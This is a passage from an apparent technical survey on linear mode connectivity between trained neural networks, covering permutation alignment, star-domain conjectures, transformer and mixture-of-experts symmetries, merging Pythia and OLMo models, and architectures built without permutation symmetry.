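*Mode Combinability* tested the whole triangle between three ResNet-20s at 40 times the usual width, after aligning two of them with the third. Test accuracy stayed above 91% throughout, and the best network was inside the triangle. This is evidence that those three networks lie in a convex low-loss region, which is more than strong connectivity requires.

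The study also explored the space around the line between two aligned networks. On the line, every weight is mixed in the same proportion. If each weight has its own proportion between 0 and 1, the possible mixtures fill a box with the two networks at opposite corners. The paper uses the term "mode combinability" for low loss throughout much of this box.

For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, choosing every proportion at random lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in the mixtures sampled. Taking each weight at random from one network or the other lowered it by at most 4.2 points. Mixtures of this second kind are corners of the box, as far from its centre as the two original networks. But always taking the weight with the smaller absolute value gave a network with low accuracy, so the low-loss region doesn't fill the box. Random mixtures can easily miss such corners, because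 they amount to adding random noise to a point on the line.

The researchers also randomly re-paired all the channels in one layer at a time, and for four of the layers they tried, the combined network still performed well. Many pairings may therefore matter very little, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues' direct and indirect permutations differed so much.

### Choosing all the permutations together

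Instead of aligning every network with one reference network, a search can choose all the permutations together. Crisostomi does this by mapping every network into a shared space, which he calls the universe. If P^A maps from this space to A's neuron order, and (P^B)ᵀ maps from B's order to the shared space, the permutation from B to A is

P^AB = P^A(P^B)ᵀ

Going from A to C, from C to B and back to A then gives

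P^AB P^BC P^CA = P^A(P^B)ᵀP^B(P^C)ᵀP^C(P^A)ᵀ = I

Every neuron therefore returns to where it started, unlike in the example with the three directions. Ordinary weight matching doesn't guarantee this even for two networks, since the permutation it finds from A to B may not be the inverse of the one it finds from B to A. Consistent permutations let us average many networks in one shared order, but they don't guarantee low barriers.

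Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, extend the straight-through method to several networks at once. They confirm that methods designed for pairs can fail to bring several networks into one convex low-loss basin. When they reordered the networks jointly, the average of all the networks had nearly the same test loss as the originals, and the barriers between every pair of reordered networks were small. The loss surface around the average also became flatter as they added more networks.

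These results are the most direct support for strong connectivity, because each network has one ordering that works with all the others in the group. They also suggest that the straight-through method failed the three-network test because it chose the permutations separately. A low loss at the average is further evidence for a convex region, though the average is only one point in that region. Success with one group doesn't guarantee that the next network trained will have an ordering that works with all the others.

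### A star instead of a convex basin

For networks of ordinary width, matching often leaves a barrier even between two networks. In *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) propose a weaker condition. They conjecture that some solution is linearly connected to every other solution, after a suitable reordering of each. The solutions would then form a star domain, which is a set with at least one central point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Lines between the other points may leave the set, as they do between the tips of a drawn star.

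This is weaker than weak connectivity, because if every pair of networks has a suitable permutation, any network can serve as the centre once one reorders each of the others to fit it. A star also connects each pair of reordered networks by a path with a single bend, like Garipov and colleagues' chains, but all the pairs share the same bend.

Sonthalia and colleagues look for a centre by training one:

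1. Train a set of ordinary networks independently, and choose a starting point for the centre.
2. At the start of each epoch, use weight matching to align every ordinary network with the centre.
3. At each step, pick one of these networks and a random point on the line from the centre to it. Compute the loss there, and adjust only the centre to reduce it.

With 50 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, this produced a centre with almost no barrier to any of them. This is limited evidence, because the method had trained the centre on the lines connecting it to those networks. A better test uses networks that were not involved in finding the centre. The table gives training losses and barriers after weight matching, using Entezari and colleagues' formula for the barriers.

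| Data and network | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, centre | Barrier, two ordinary networks | Barrier, centre and new network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.383 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.515 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.001 | 0.157 | 4.634 | 1.729 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 2.905 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.711 | 1.380 | 5.948 | 2.794 |

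The centre always has a lower barrier to a new network than ordinary networks have to each other. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier is fairly close to zero and was still falling when the researchers stopped at 50 training networks. This supports an approximate star, but the DenseNet and ImageNet barriers are too high to support one. In both of those cases, the centre also fits the training data much worse than an ordinary network does. The barrier doesn't reflect this poor fit, because its formula subtracts a weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

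Sonthalia and colleagues also state a theorem for linear networks with one input, one hidden layer, and incoming and outgoing weight vectors of length 1. It says that, as width grows, a randomly chosen zero-loss solution almost certainly has a negligible barrier to every other one after reordering the neurons. As stated, this can't be right. If the target is f(x) = x, one solution has all its weight on a single neuron, while a random solution in a wide network has its weight spread thinly over many. Whatever the ordering, the network halfway between them outputs only about x/2. The claim holds for this target if both solutions are random, since sorting their neurons by weight makes them nearly identical.

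Sonthalia and colleagues expect a star to appear at smaller widths than a convex basin. Their experiments with residual networks of one to eight times the usual width only partly support this. At each width, the barrier from the centre to a new network was about a third of the barrier between two ordinary networks (about 0.004 and 0.012 at eight times the usual width). The barrier from the centre therefore falls below any fixed threshold at a smaller width, but if the ratio stays constant, both barriers approach zero together. On this evidence, the star reflects lower barriers from the centre, not a separate stage before the solutions form a convex basin.

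## Symmetries and connectivity in transformers

Most of the networks aligned so far were image classifiers, whose hidden layers have few symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. Transformers have larger symmetry groups because some of their weight matrices multiply each other with no activation function in between. A method that only reorders neurons therefore leaves much of a transformer unaligned.

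### What a transformer computes

A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) as a vector of d numbers. These vectors are the rows of a matrix X, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back, so the same d coordinates run through the whole network. Before each reading, a normalisation step fixes the scale of every vector. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

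RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads, and each head has a query, a key, a value and an output matrix. If X is the normalised stream and W_Q has k columns, a head computes

softmax(XW_Q (XW_K)ᵀ / √k) · XW_V W_O

The softmax weights determine how much each token takes from every other token. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately using an ordinary network with one hidden layer.

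### The symmetries of each part

In the table, M is any invertible k × k matrix, P is a permutation matrix, and G is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection).

| Part | Change to the parameters | Why the output stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of a layer | Reorder whole heads | The layer adds up their outputs |
| Query and key | Replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ | W_Q M M⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ |
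| Value and output | Replace W_V by W_V M and W_O by M⁻¹W_O | W_V M M⁻¹W_O = W_V W_O |
| Residual stream | Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by G from the right, and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ from the left | GGᵀ = I, and RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G |
| Feed-forward layer | Reorder the hidden neurons | PPᵀ = I |

The residual-stream symmetry holds because a rotation G doesn't change the length of a vector x, so RMSNorm divides x and xG by the same number. All layers must use the same G because they share one stream.

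Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the redundant query and key weights. If H heads divide the d coordinates evenly, each head has dimension k = d/H and 2dk query and key weights. M has k² free entries, so the redundant share is k²/(2dk) = 1/(2H), which is 50% for one head and about 4% for twelve.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices account for every symmetry of attention layers, except at a negligible set of parameter settings. They know of no such result for a whole deep transformer.

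### A rotation that no permutation can undo

Take a stream with two coordinates and leave out the normalisation. Network A writes two signals to the stream with the identity matrix I and reads them with I. Network B writes them with

G = (1/√2) · [1 1; −1 1]

which is a rotation by 45°, and reads them with Gᵀ. (The semicolon separates the rows.) Both networks return the signals unchanged. If B's coordinates keep their order, averaging the weights gives

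½(I + G) · ½(I + Gᵀ) = ¼(2I + G + Gᵀ) ≈ 0.85 · I

so the averaged network loses 15% of every signal. The only other permutation swaps B's two coordinates. The averaged network then computes ½(I + S), where S = (1/√2) · [1 1; 1 −1] is a reflection, and one combination of the signals disappears completely. Multiplying B's writing matrix by Gᵀ and its reading matrix by G turns B into A, and the loss disappears.

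Larger rotations lose more of the signal when A and B are averaged. If B's coordinates are rotated by an angle θ relative to A's, the average keeps (1 + cos θ)/2 of the signal, which is half at 90° and none at 180°.

The rotations between trained transformers appear to be large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different seeds. The best-fitting rotation between two copies' streams was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. No permutation comes close to such a rotation, because the entries of a random rotation in a stream with 512 coordinates are typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, while a permutation has a single 1 in each row.

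A rotation fitted to two unrelated streams would also look random, so McCann's other test is more informative. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features, on one copy's activations. Applied to another copy's activations, it did worse than always predicting the mean. After a single rotation, it explained 85–99% of the variance at the points tested inside Pythia, close to its performance on the original copy. This suggests the streams contain much the same information in different coordinates, but it doesn't show that the copies' weights can be averaged.

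### Details that shrink the group

Most normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation mixes coordinates with different gains, so only reorderings and sign flips remain as symmetries. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* used exactly these to align its two language models. But one can move the gains γ into the next weight matrix:

RMSNorm_γ(x) W = RMSNorm(x) · diag(γ)W

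With every gain set to 1, the network computes the same function as before, and rotations are symmetries again.

LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, so only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged remain symmetries. To allow all rotations, researchers move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream and replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Each endpoint still computes its original function, but the networks on the straight line between them have a slightly different architecture from the original models. Tran and colleagues therefore call the result a variant of linear mode connectivity.

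The way a transformer encodes word order matters too. Sinusoidal encodings, which add a fixed vector to each token, leave the attention symmetries intact. Rotary encodings, now common in language models, insert a rotation R between query and key that depends on the distance between two tokens:

x_m W_Q R_{m−n} W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

M now cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues show that it must then consist of 2 × 2 blocks that each rotate and scale one pair of coordinates. For a head with k = 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 4,096 to 64. The value and output matrices keep their full symmetry. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a key matrix, so they must also share M, which reduces the freedom further.

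### Alignment beyond permutations

Early methods for aligning transformers lowered the loss barriers between models but did not remove them. In 2023, Imfeld and colleagues adapted optimal transport to attention heads and residual connections, so that a neuron in one model could match a mixture of neurons in another. Verma and Elbayad aligned BERT language models in 2024 using correlations between their activations.

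*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extended alignment to permutations, semi-permutations, orthogonal maps and invertible maps. A semi-permutation can split one ReLU neuron or attention head into several weighted copies. It differs from an ordinary permutation only when the networks have different widths.

They align network B with network A as follows:

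1. Collect the weights that read from or write to the stream, and compute the rotation that brings B's closest to A's. This problem has an exact solution.
2. Pair the heads by comparing W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on M.
3. Pair the feed-forward neurons by weight matching, and repeat the steps.
4. Refine the result by gradient descent on the loss of mixtures near the midpoint.

Steps 1 to 3 extend weight matching to transformers, and step 4 turns it into learned matching. The table gives test-loss barriers, calculated with Entezari and colleagues' formula. The vision transformers have six layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The language models are small versions of GPT-2 with six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, trained on a collection of books.

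| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching (Verma and Elbayad's method) | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream permuted only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision transformers reached a zero barrier, but the language models did not. Neither rotation nor training on the loss was enough on its own. Training the alignment doesn't make the vision result any less valid, because every map in the table rewrites B in different coordinates without changing its function.

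The refinement in step 4 mainly adjusted the rotation, usually by less than 45° in any plane, and hardly changed the pairing of heads and neurons. It needed a good starting point. When it started from weight matching, the barrier between vision transformers vanished within two epochs, but without weight matching a barrier remained after fifteen.

Theus and colleagues don't search for the invertible matrices inside the heads. Tran and colleagues tested how much these matrices matter by replacing the first attention layer of small transformers with a newly initialised one and training only that layer. Reordering the heads alone left 62–91% of the loss barrier between two such networks. Also aligning the matrices inside each head reduced this to about 7–12%.

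### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts. A gate scores the experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights based on these scores:

Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(s₁(x), …, sₙ(x)) Eᵢ(x), with sᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

A dense mixture uses every expert, and a sparse one uses only those with the highest scores. Reordering the experts along with their gate parameters wᵢ and bᵢ doesn't change the output. Neither does adding the same vector to every wᵢ or the same number to every bᵢ, since a softmax doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under mild conditions, these are the only symmetries of a dense gate. They prove a similar result for sparse gates that select at least two experts.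 If the gate selects only one, multiplying all the scores by a positive number also leaves the output unchanged.

Only the order of the experts affects the barrier. Shifting the gate in one network shifts all the scores equally at every point on the line, so the shift cancels there too. The matching method therefore pairs the experts by their gate weights or their internal weights, then pairs the neurons within each pair of experts.

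This worked for dense, sparse and shared-expert mixtures in vision transformers and GPT-2, on datasets up to the size of ImageNet and the One Billion Word text collection. On CIFAR-10, matching reduced the loss barrier between six-layer vision transformers to 4–11% of its original height.

However, the experiments don't establish connectivity between mixture-of-experts models trained separately from scratch, because only the experts and gates started from different random weights. The rest of each network came from one pretrained transformer and stayed frozen, even when mixtures replaced the feed-forward layers throughout. The frozen parts fix the coordinates of the residual stream, so no rotation is needed to align the networks. Crisostomi similarly says that fine-tuned models are easier to merge than models trained from different seeds because pretraining has already fixed the arrangement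 of their neurons.

### Up to seven billion parameters

The evidence for larger transformers is mixed. Tran and colleagues (2026) also re-initialised and trained all the attention and feed-forward blocks. After matching, they found linear connectivity on small datasets, but not on ImageNet or any of three large text collections. They suggest that the landscape becomes too complex at this scale, but acknowledge that a better alignment might exist. Their method matched the heads and neurons but didn't rotate the residual stream, so a missed alignment is a plausible explanation.

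Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, learn a rotation, a scale and the matrices inside the heads for both networks by minimising the loss at random points on the line between them. Transforming one network would be enough in principle, but transforming both makes good transformations easier to find. For Pythia-160M, weight matching lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04, while Theus and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.39 and transforming both networks lowered it to 0.18. A failed weight match is therefore very weak evidence against connectivity in transformers of this size.

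The table shows their results on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The barrier is the highest loss along the path minus the mean loss at the endpoints, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

| Models | Barrier before | Barrier after | Perplexity at endpoints | Lowest on line | Highest on line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3, 64.7 | 45.4 | 82.5 |
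| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7, 17.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2, 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8, 11.6 | 9.8 | 51.8 |

The low Pythia barriers make the networks seem better connected than they are. Near the ends of the line, the mixed networks predict WikiText much better than either original, probably because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText. Measured from the lowest point on the line, the barrier for Pythia-6.9B is 0.48. The merged networks also did much worse on other tasks. A merged Pythia-1B answered 64% of the questions in a science test correctly, while the original answered 84%. For the largest vision transformers, ImageNet accuracy fell from 86% and 83% at the ends of the line to 69% between them.

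The Pythia pairs may also have started from the same random weights. In each pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. Li and Shen call the models independently trained but don't give their initialisation seeds. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the original Pythia-160M used seed 1234 for both initialisation and data order. If its counterpart used the same seed, the pair tests only whether the two models can be reconnected after training on different data.

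The clearest zero barrier between transformers with different initialisations is still the one Theus and colleagues found between vision transformers with only about three million parameters. Researchers have tried models more than two thousand times as large, but none of these has reached a zero barrier.

*PolyPythias* (2025) makes a cleaner test possible at intermediate sizes. It provides ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with different seeds for the initialisation and the data order. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the separate "weight-seed" versions don't vary the initialisation, so they are unsuitable for this test.

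## Networks built without permutation symmetry

If the arbitrary order of neurons causes the loss barriers between trained networks, then networks whose neurons can't be reordered without changing the network's function should be connected by a straight path of low loss without alignment. Lim and colleagues tested this prediction by building such networks in two ways.

### Two ways to break the symmetry

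In a fixed-weight network (W-asymmetric in the paper), some of each neuron's incoming weights are constants that training never changes. The positions of these constants differ from neuron to neuron. A layer's weight matrix is

M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, W holds the trainable weights and F holds random constants. The mask M has a 1 wherever a weight is trainable and a 0 elsewhere. Swapping two neurons would put constants in positions where the architecture doesn't allow them. In the earlier two-neuron example, fixing w₁ at 1 rules out setting B, where w₁ is −1. In every remaining zero-loss solution, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones.

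Lim and colleagues prove that no relabelling of the hidden neurons preserves the pattern of connections if the rows of each mask all differ and none consists only of zeros. The proof covers only fixed weights of zero, which amount to missing connections, while the experiments use large random constants. Lim and colleagues expect large constants to remove rescaling symmetries too, but have not proved it. Some redundancy can remain, because a sufficiently wide four-layer fixed-weight network can exactly reproduce any given ordinary two-layer network, and each reordering of the small network's hidden neurons gives the large one another parameter setting with the same function.

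A mixing network (σ-asymmetric in the paper) keeps all its weights trainable but has a different activation function:

σ(z) = z ⊙ s(Fz), with s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

Here z is the list of signals arriving at the layer and F is a fixed random matrix. Each neuron's output now depends on the signals at all the neurons in its layer, through its own row of F. Swapping two neurons would therefore pair each one with the other's row.

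For networks with one hidden layer and square, invertible weight matrices, Lim and colleagues prove that different parameter settings always compute different functions if the identity is the only choice of invertible matrices A and B that satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. They also prove that their activation function almost surely rules out reorderings and rescalings as A and B, but they don't rule out other matrices. The two results therefore don't prove that mixing networks have no symmetries.

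### Barriers without alignment

Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different initialisations but gave both networks in each pair the same masks and constants. The table shows how far the test loss at the midpoint rises above the mean loss of the endpoints, averaged over at least five pairs. The "aligned" column gives results for ordinary networks matched using the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues. The graph network classifies the papers in a citation network by subject.

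| Network and data | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned | Mixing | Fixed-weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network, digits | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times usual width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citations | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The fixed-weight networks fit the prediction well. In the wide ResNet, the barrier nearly disappears even though constants replace only about 6% of the weights. At the usual width, a substantial barrier remains, and its size varies a lot between pairs of networks.

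The comparison with aligned networks is less reliable, because the barrier after alignment depended heavily on the training schedule. When Lim and colleagues shortened the learning-rate warmup from 20 epochs to one, the barrier between aligned ResNet-20s rose from about 2 to 4.2, while the barrier between fixed-weight networks stayed below 1.

The mixing networks fit the prediction much less well. Their barriers are lower than those of ordinary networks but higher than those that remain after matching. For the ResNets, this modest improvement may have another cause, because the mixing versions were unstable in training and needed one-tenth the peak learning rate.

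### Three further comparisons

Bayesian training learns a probability distribution over parameter settings instead of a single setting. Lim and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution, which has one peak, but the true distribution has a peak for every reordered copy of a solution, so removing the copies should help. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, ordinary 16-layer networks reached an accuracy of 13.5%, barely better than guessing, while the fixed-weight versions reached 55.2%. With 8 layers, however, the ordinary networks reached 56.4% and the fixed-weight versions 57.1%, and for ResNet-20 both reached about 82%. An 8-layer network has permutation symmetries too, so the failure at 16 layers probably has more to do with depth than with symmetry.

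In another test, networks were trained to predict a classifier's test accuracy from its weights, using 10,000 small ordinary ResNets and 10,000 fixed-weight ones. A plain network that reads the weights as one long list explained 33% of the variance in accuracy among the ordinary classifiers and 59% among the fixed-weight ones. However, a predictor that ignores neuron order by design also improved, from 86% to 94%, and neuron order can't explain that gain.

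They also followed the straight line from a network's initial parameters to its trained ones. The training loss fell all the way along this line for 26% of ordinary ResNets, 87% of mixing ResNets and all 300 fixed-weight ResNets. Both ends of the line belong to the same run, so a mismatch in neuron order between runs can't explain the difference. The new architectures seem to change the loss landscape in other ways too.

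### What else the constants do

Both fixed-weight networks in a pair share the same constants. Lim and colleagues found that these constants had to be far larger than typical trainable weights, for example with a standard deviation of 1 compared with about 0.03 for the trainable weights. In the second layer of the digit classifier, 64 of each neuron's 512 incoming weights are constants. With those standard deviations, the constants contribute about 64 to the squared length of the neuron's weight vector and the 448 trainable weights contribute about 0.45, so the constants make up about 99% of the total. Even if two runs learned unrelated trainable weights, the weight vectors of neurons in the same position would still point in almost the same direction.

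So the experiment removes the reordered copies and also makes the same neuron more likely to play the same role in both networks. In the two-neuron example, fixing w₁ at 1 has both effects.

The constants do not bring the trainable weights closer together. Pairs of fixed-weight graph networks were almost as far apart as ordinary pairs, although their average barrier was 0.069, compared with 1.448 for ordinary pairs. In the collection of small ResNets, the fixed-weight networks were further apart than the ordinary ones. One would expect this if the large constants keep the neurons' behaviour similar even when the trainable weights differ.

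Fixed-weight networks are also harder to train. An ordinary ResNet took 11 epochs to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most strongly asymmetric version took 72. The fixed-weight graph networks reached 70.7% training accuracy, compared with 84.6% for ordinary ones, although validation accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. A looser fit to the training data may by itself make networks easier to connect. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than symmetry, including the size of the constants, may cause the differences they observed.

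A simpler intervention failed completely. Giving each neuron a different fixed bias also prevents neurons from simply trading places, but the barriers between ResNet-20s trained this way ranged from 3.8 to 10.6, compared with 3.3 for ordinary networks. (In a plain ReLU layer, two neurons whose biases have the same sign can still exchange roles by rescaling their weights.)

### Neurons that remain interchangeable on the data

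Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why removing an exact symmetry can have so little effect. A symmetry must preserve the network's output on every possible input, but training depends only on the inputs that occur. They define two quantities for each neuron:

- Its effective function class is the set of functions it can compute on the inputs it actually receives.
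- The realisation cost of a function is the length of the shortest vector of trainable weights with which the neuron can compute it. If the neuron can't compute it at all, the cost is infinite.

Weight decay favours small weights, so training tends to divide features among neurons in the way that needs the smallest weights. If two neurons can swap features without needing larger weights, the random initialisation determines which neuron learns which feature, as in an ordinary network. Neurons are identifiable if each one learns the same feature in every run.

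An example from the paper has two neurons and four inputs, but the inputs depend on only two numbers, p and q:

x = (p, εp, q, εq)

The first neuron can read only x₁ and x₄, and the second only x₂ and x₃. All the constants are zero.

| Neuron | Weight needed to read p | Weight needed to read q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1/ε |
| 2 | 1/ε | 1 |

If ε is 0.1, the total squared weight is 2 when the first neuron reads p and the second reads q, and 200 when they are swapped, so different runs should settle on the first arrangement. If ε is 1, both arrangements have a total squared weight of 2. The masks still differ, so the architecture has no exact permutation symmetry, but the neurons are perfectly interchangeable on these data.

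The barrier reappears when neurons are interchangeable. Suppose ε is 1, the output weights are fixed at 1 and the target is relu(p) + relu(q). In run A, the first neuron computes relu(p) and the second computes relu(q). In run B, the roles are swapped. If we average the weights of the two runs, both neurons compute relu((p + q)/2), so the network outputs relu(p + q). For p = 1 and q = −1, this output is 0, while the target is 1.

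More generally, suppose the inputs to a layer vary in only k dimensions. A neuron's response within those dimensions is then a vector a with k entries, and the squared cost of producing it is

(a − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − v)

Here v is the response that the neuron's constants produce on their own, and S depends on which of its weights are trainable. Neurons can therefore differ in their masks, which change S, or their constants, which change v. The formula assumes that S is invertible. If it isn't, the neuron can't produce some responses.

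Bürgin and colleagues prove that random masks make little difference when the variation in the data is spread over many inputs. A neuron that can't read one pixel, for example, can often recover its value from correlated pixels. Large constants are much more effective. When they dominate the trainable weights, the extra squared cost of swapping neurons i and j is approximately

2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/μ

where μ is the share of weights that are trainable. The more dimensions the data have, the more room there is to keep the vectors v apart. With two dimensions, doubling the number of neurons roughly halves the smallest gap between them, but with 32 dimensions it shrinks the gap by only about 4%. Fixed biases differ along a single dimension, so they leave many pairs of neurons nearly interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues think this is probably why fixing the biases failed.

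### Masks without large constants

To separate the loss of exact symmetry from the effect of large constants, Bürgin and colleagues also trained networks with the same masks but all constants set to zero. They trained eight pairs of each kind of network and measured training accuracy along the line between the two networks in each pair. Digit classifiers with masks alone had a large barrier, like ordinary ones. Large constants removed the barrier for digit classifiers and reduced it for wide ResNets.

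They then reordered the neurons of one network in each pair by activation matching. A reordered network no longer fits its mask, so for this step they treated both networks as ordinary ones. Matching lowered the barrier between networks that had only masks about as much as it did between ordinary networks. So most of that barrier came from a mismatch in neuron order, even though the architecture had no exact permutation symmetry. This result supports Entezari and colleagues' explanation, as long as that explanation includes reorderings that preserve the function only approximately and only on the data.

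Activation matching also directly tests whether neurons are identifiable. With large enough constants, pairing each neuron with the one in the same position was nearly as good as the best pairing found. In the mixing versions of the digit classifier, same-position pairing was no better than random pairing. The mixing activation function therefore leaves neurons interchangeable in practice, which is consistent with its high barriers in Lim and colleagues' table.

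Two experiments on artificial data tested the theory's predictions:

- With 64 neurons per layer and large constants, Bürgin and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in the data. Training accuracy at the midpoint dropped by 46 percentage points with two dimensions, 16 with eight and 6 with 32. These figures come from only two pairs each.
- With masks alone, they fed two numbers to a network with 20 inputs and varied how many inputs carried a copy of each number. The barrier was low when each number appeared only once and high when it appeared ten times. Masks can therefore be enough if neurons have no other way to get the information they are missing.

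Large constants also lower the barrier in a way that has little to do with symmetry. A ReLU neuron is nonlinear only where its incoming signal crosses zero. If the constants determine the sign of that signal on almost every input, the neuron switches on for nearly the same inputs in both networks and in every network on the line between them. The layer's output is then nearly linear in its trainable weights. Bürgin and colleagues show that if each neuron's trainable part contributes at most β times as much signal as its constants, the averaged layer's output differs from the average of the two layers' outputs by at most order β^(3/2). If the whole network were exactly linear in its trainable weights, the usual losses would be convex in them, and there would be no barrier between any two solutions.

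This near-linearity limits what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this regime stays close to one with random, untrained features and can't approximate certain functions well. This may partly explain why the fixed-weight networks trained slowly. In a vision transformer, constants with a standard deviation of 1 raised the accuracy at the midpoint substantially, but it remained well below the accuracy at the endpoints, and constants twice as large made training harder. The masks didn't account for the invertible matrices inside attention heads, so some of the remaining barrier may come from those symmetries.

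### Very wide networks without alignment

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* uses ordinary networks with all their permutation symmetries, and the barrier between them disappears as they get wider. The table gives the loss barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs of networks, with the neurons in their original order and after weight matching.

| Network and data | Width | Original order | After weight matching |
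| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network, digits | 16 times usual | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Plain network, clothing images | 16 times usual | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times usual | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times usual | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Three pairs are too few to establish that matching does harm at these widths, but there is no sign that it is needed.

The researchers calibrated these losses by dividing each network's scores by the constant that minimised its loss on 20% of the test images. They then measured the loss on the rest. In very wide networks, averaging weakens the scores, and calibration enlarges them again. This is equivalent to enlarging the last layer's parameters, so the calibrated midpoint, like the rescaled networks in *REPAIR*, is not strictly on the line between the two networks. The unmodified straight line has almost no barrier in accuracy,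 but it does have one in loss.

To see why the averaged network can carry both networks' signals side by side, let z_A and z_B be the signals entering layer ℓ in the two networks, and suppose the averaged network carries (½)^(ℓ−1)(z_A + z_B) at that point. Multiplying by the averaged weights gives

½(W_A + W_B) · (½)^(ℓ−1)(z_A + z_B) = (½)^ℓ(W_A z_A + W_B z_B) + (½)^ℓ(W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last term vanishes if each network's weights map the other network's signals to zero. The ReLU must also act on the two remaining signals separately, which it does if they activate different neurons. Both conditions hold approximately in the very wide networks, where only a small share of neurons carry strong signals and the two networks' active neurons hardly overlap.

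Matched networks connect for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues found that (W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B) is close to zero in them, or equivalently that W_A z_A + W_B z_B is close to W_A z_B + W_B z_A. If the wide-network condition also held, both sums would vanish and the averaged network would have no signal. The same neurons have similar functions in matched networks, while very wide unmatched networks use different neurons that don't interfere with each other.

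Some evidence counts against the simpler explanation that the loss is so flat around very wide networks that almost any move is harmless. When the researchers moved trained networks in random directions by the distance between two independently trained ones, accuracy and loss hardly changed at large widths. But the internal activations hardly changed either, whereas two independently trained networks have clearly different activations. Flatness also wouldn't explain why the averaged network needs calibration.

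The effect depends on how the networks are trained. It disappears when weight decay is weak, although one sentence in the paper's appendix states the opposite. With Sophia, an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss, the barriers stayed clearly above zero in every case except the digit classifier, but the researchers didn't retune the training settings for Sophia. Widening the networks removed the barrier on CIFAR-100, as it did on CIFAR-10.

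Linear connectivity therefore does not always require permutation, even in ordinary architectures. At ordinary widths, or with weak weight decay, unaligned networks still have large barriers that matching often lowers. For very wide networks, however, a low barrier after matching is evidence that neuron order was the obstacle only if the same networks had a high barrier before matching, measured with the same calibration.

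## Whether connected networks compute the same thing

Two networks can be alike in at least four ways:

- They compute the same function, so their outputs agree on every possible input.
- They make the same predictions on a particular dataset.
- They have the same loss on that dataset.
- They have the same internal features, meaning that their hidden neurons respond to inputs in the same way.

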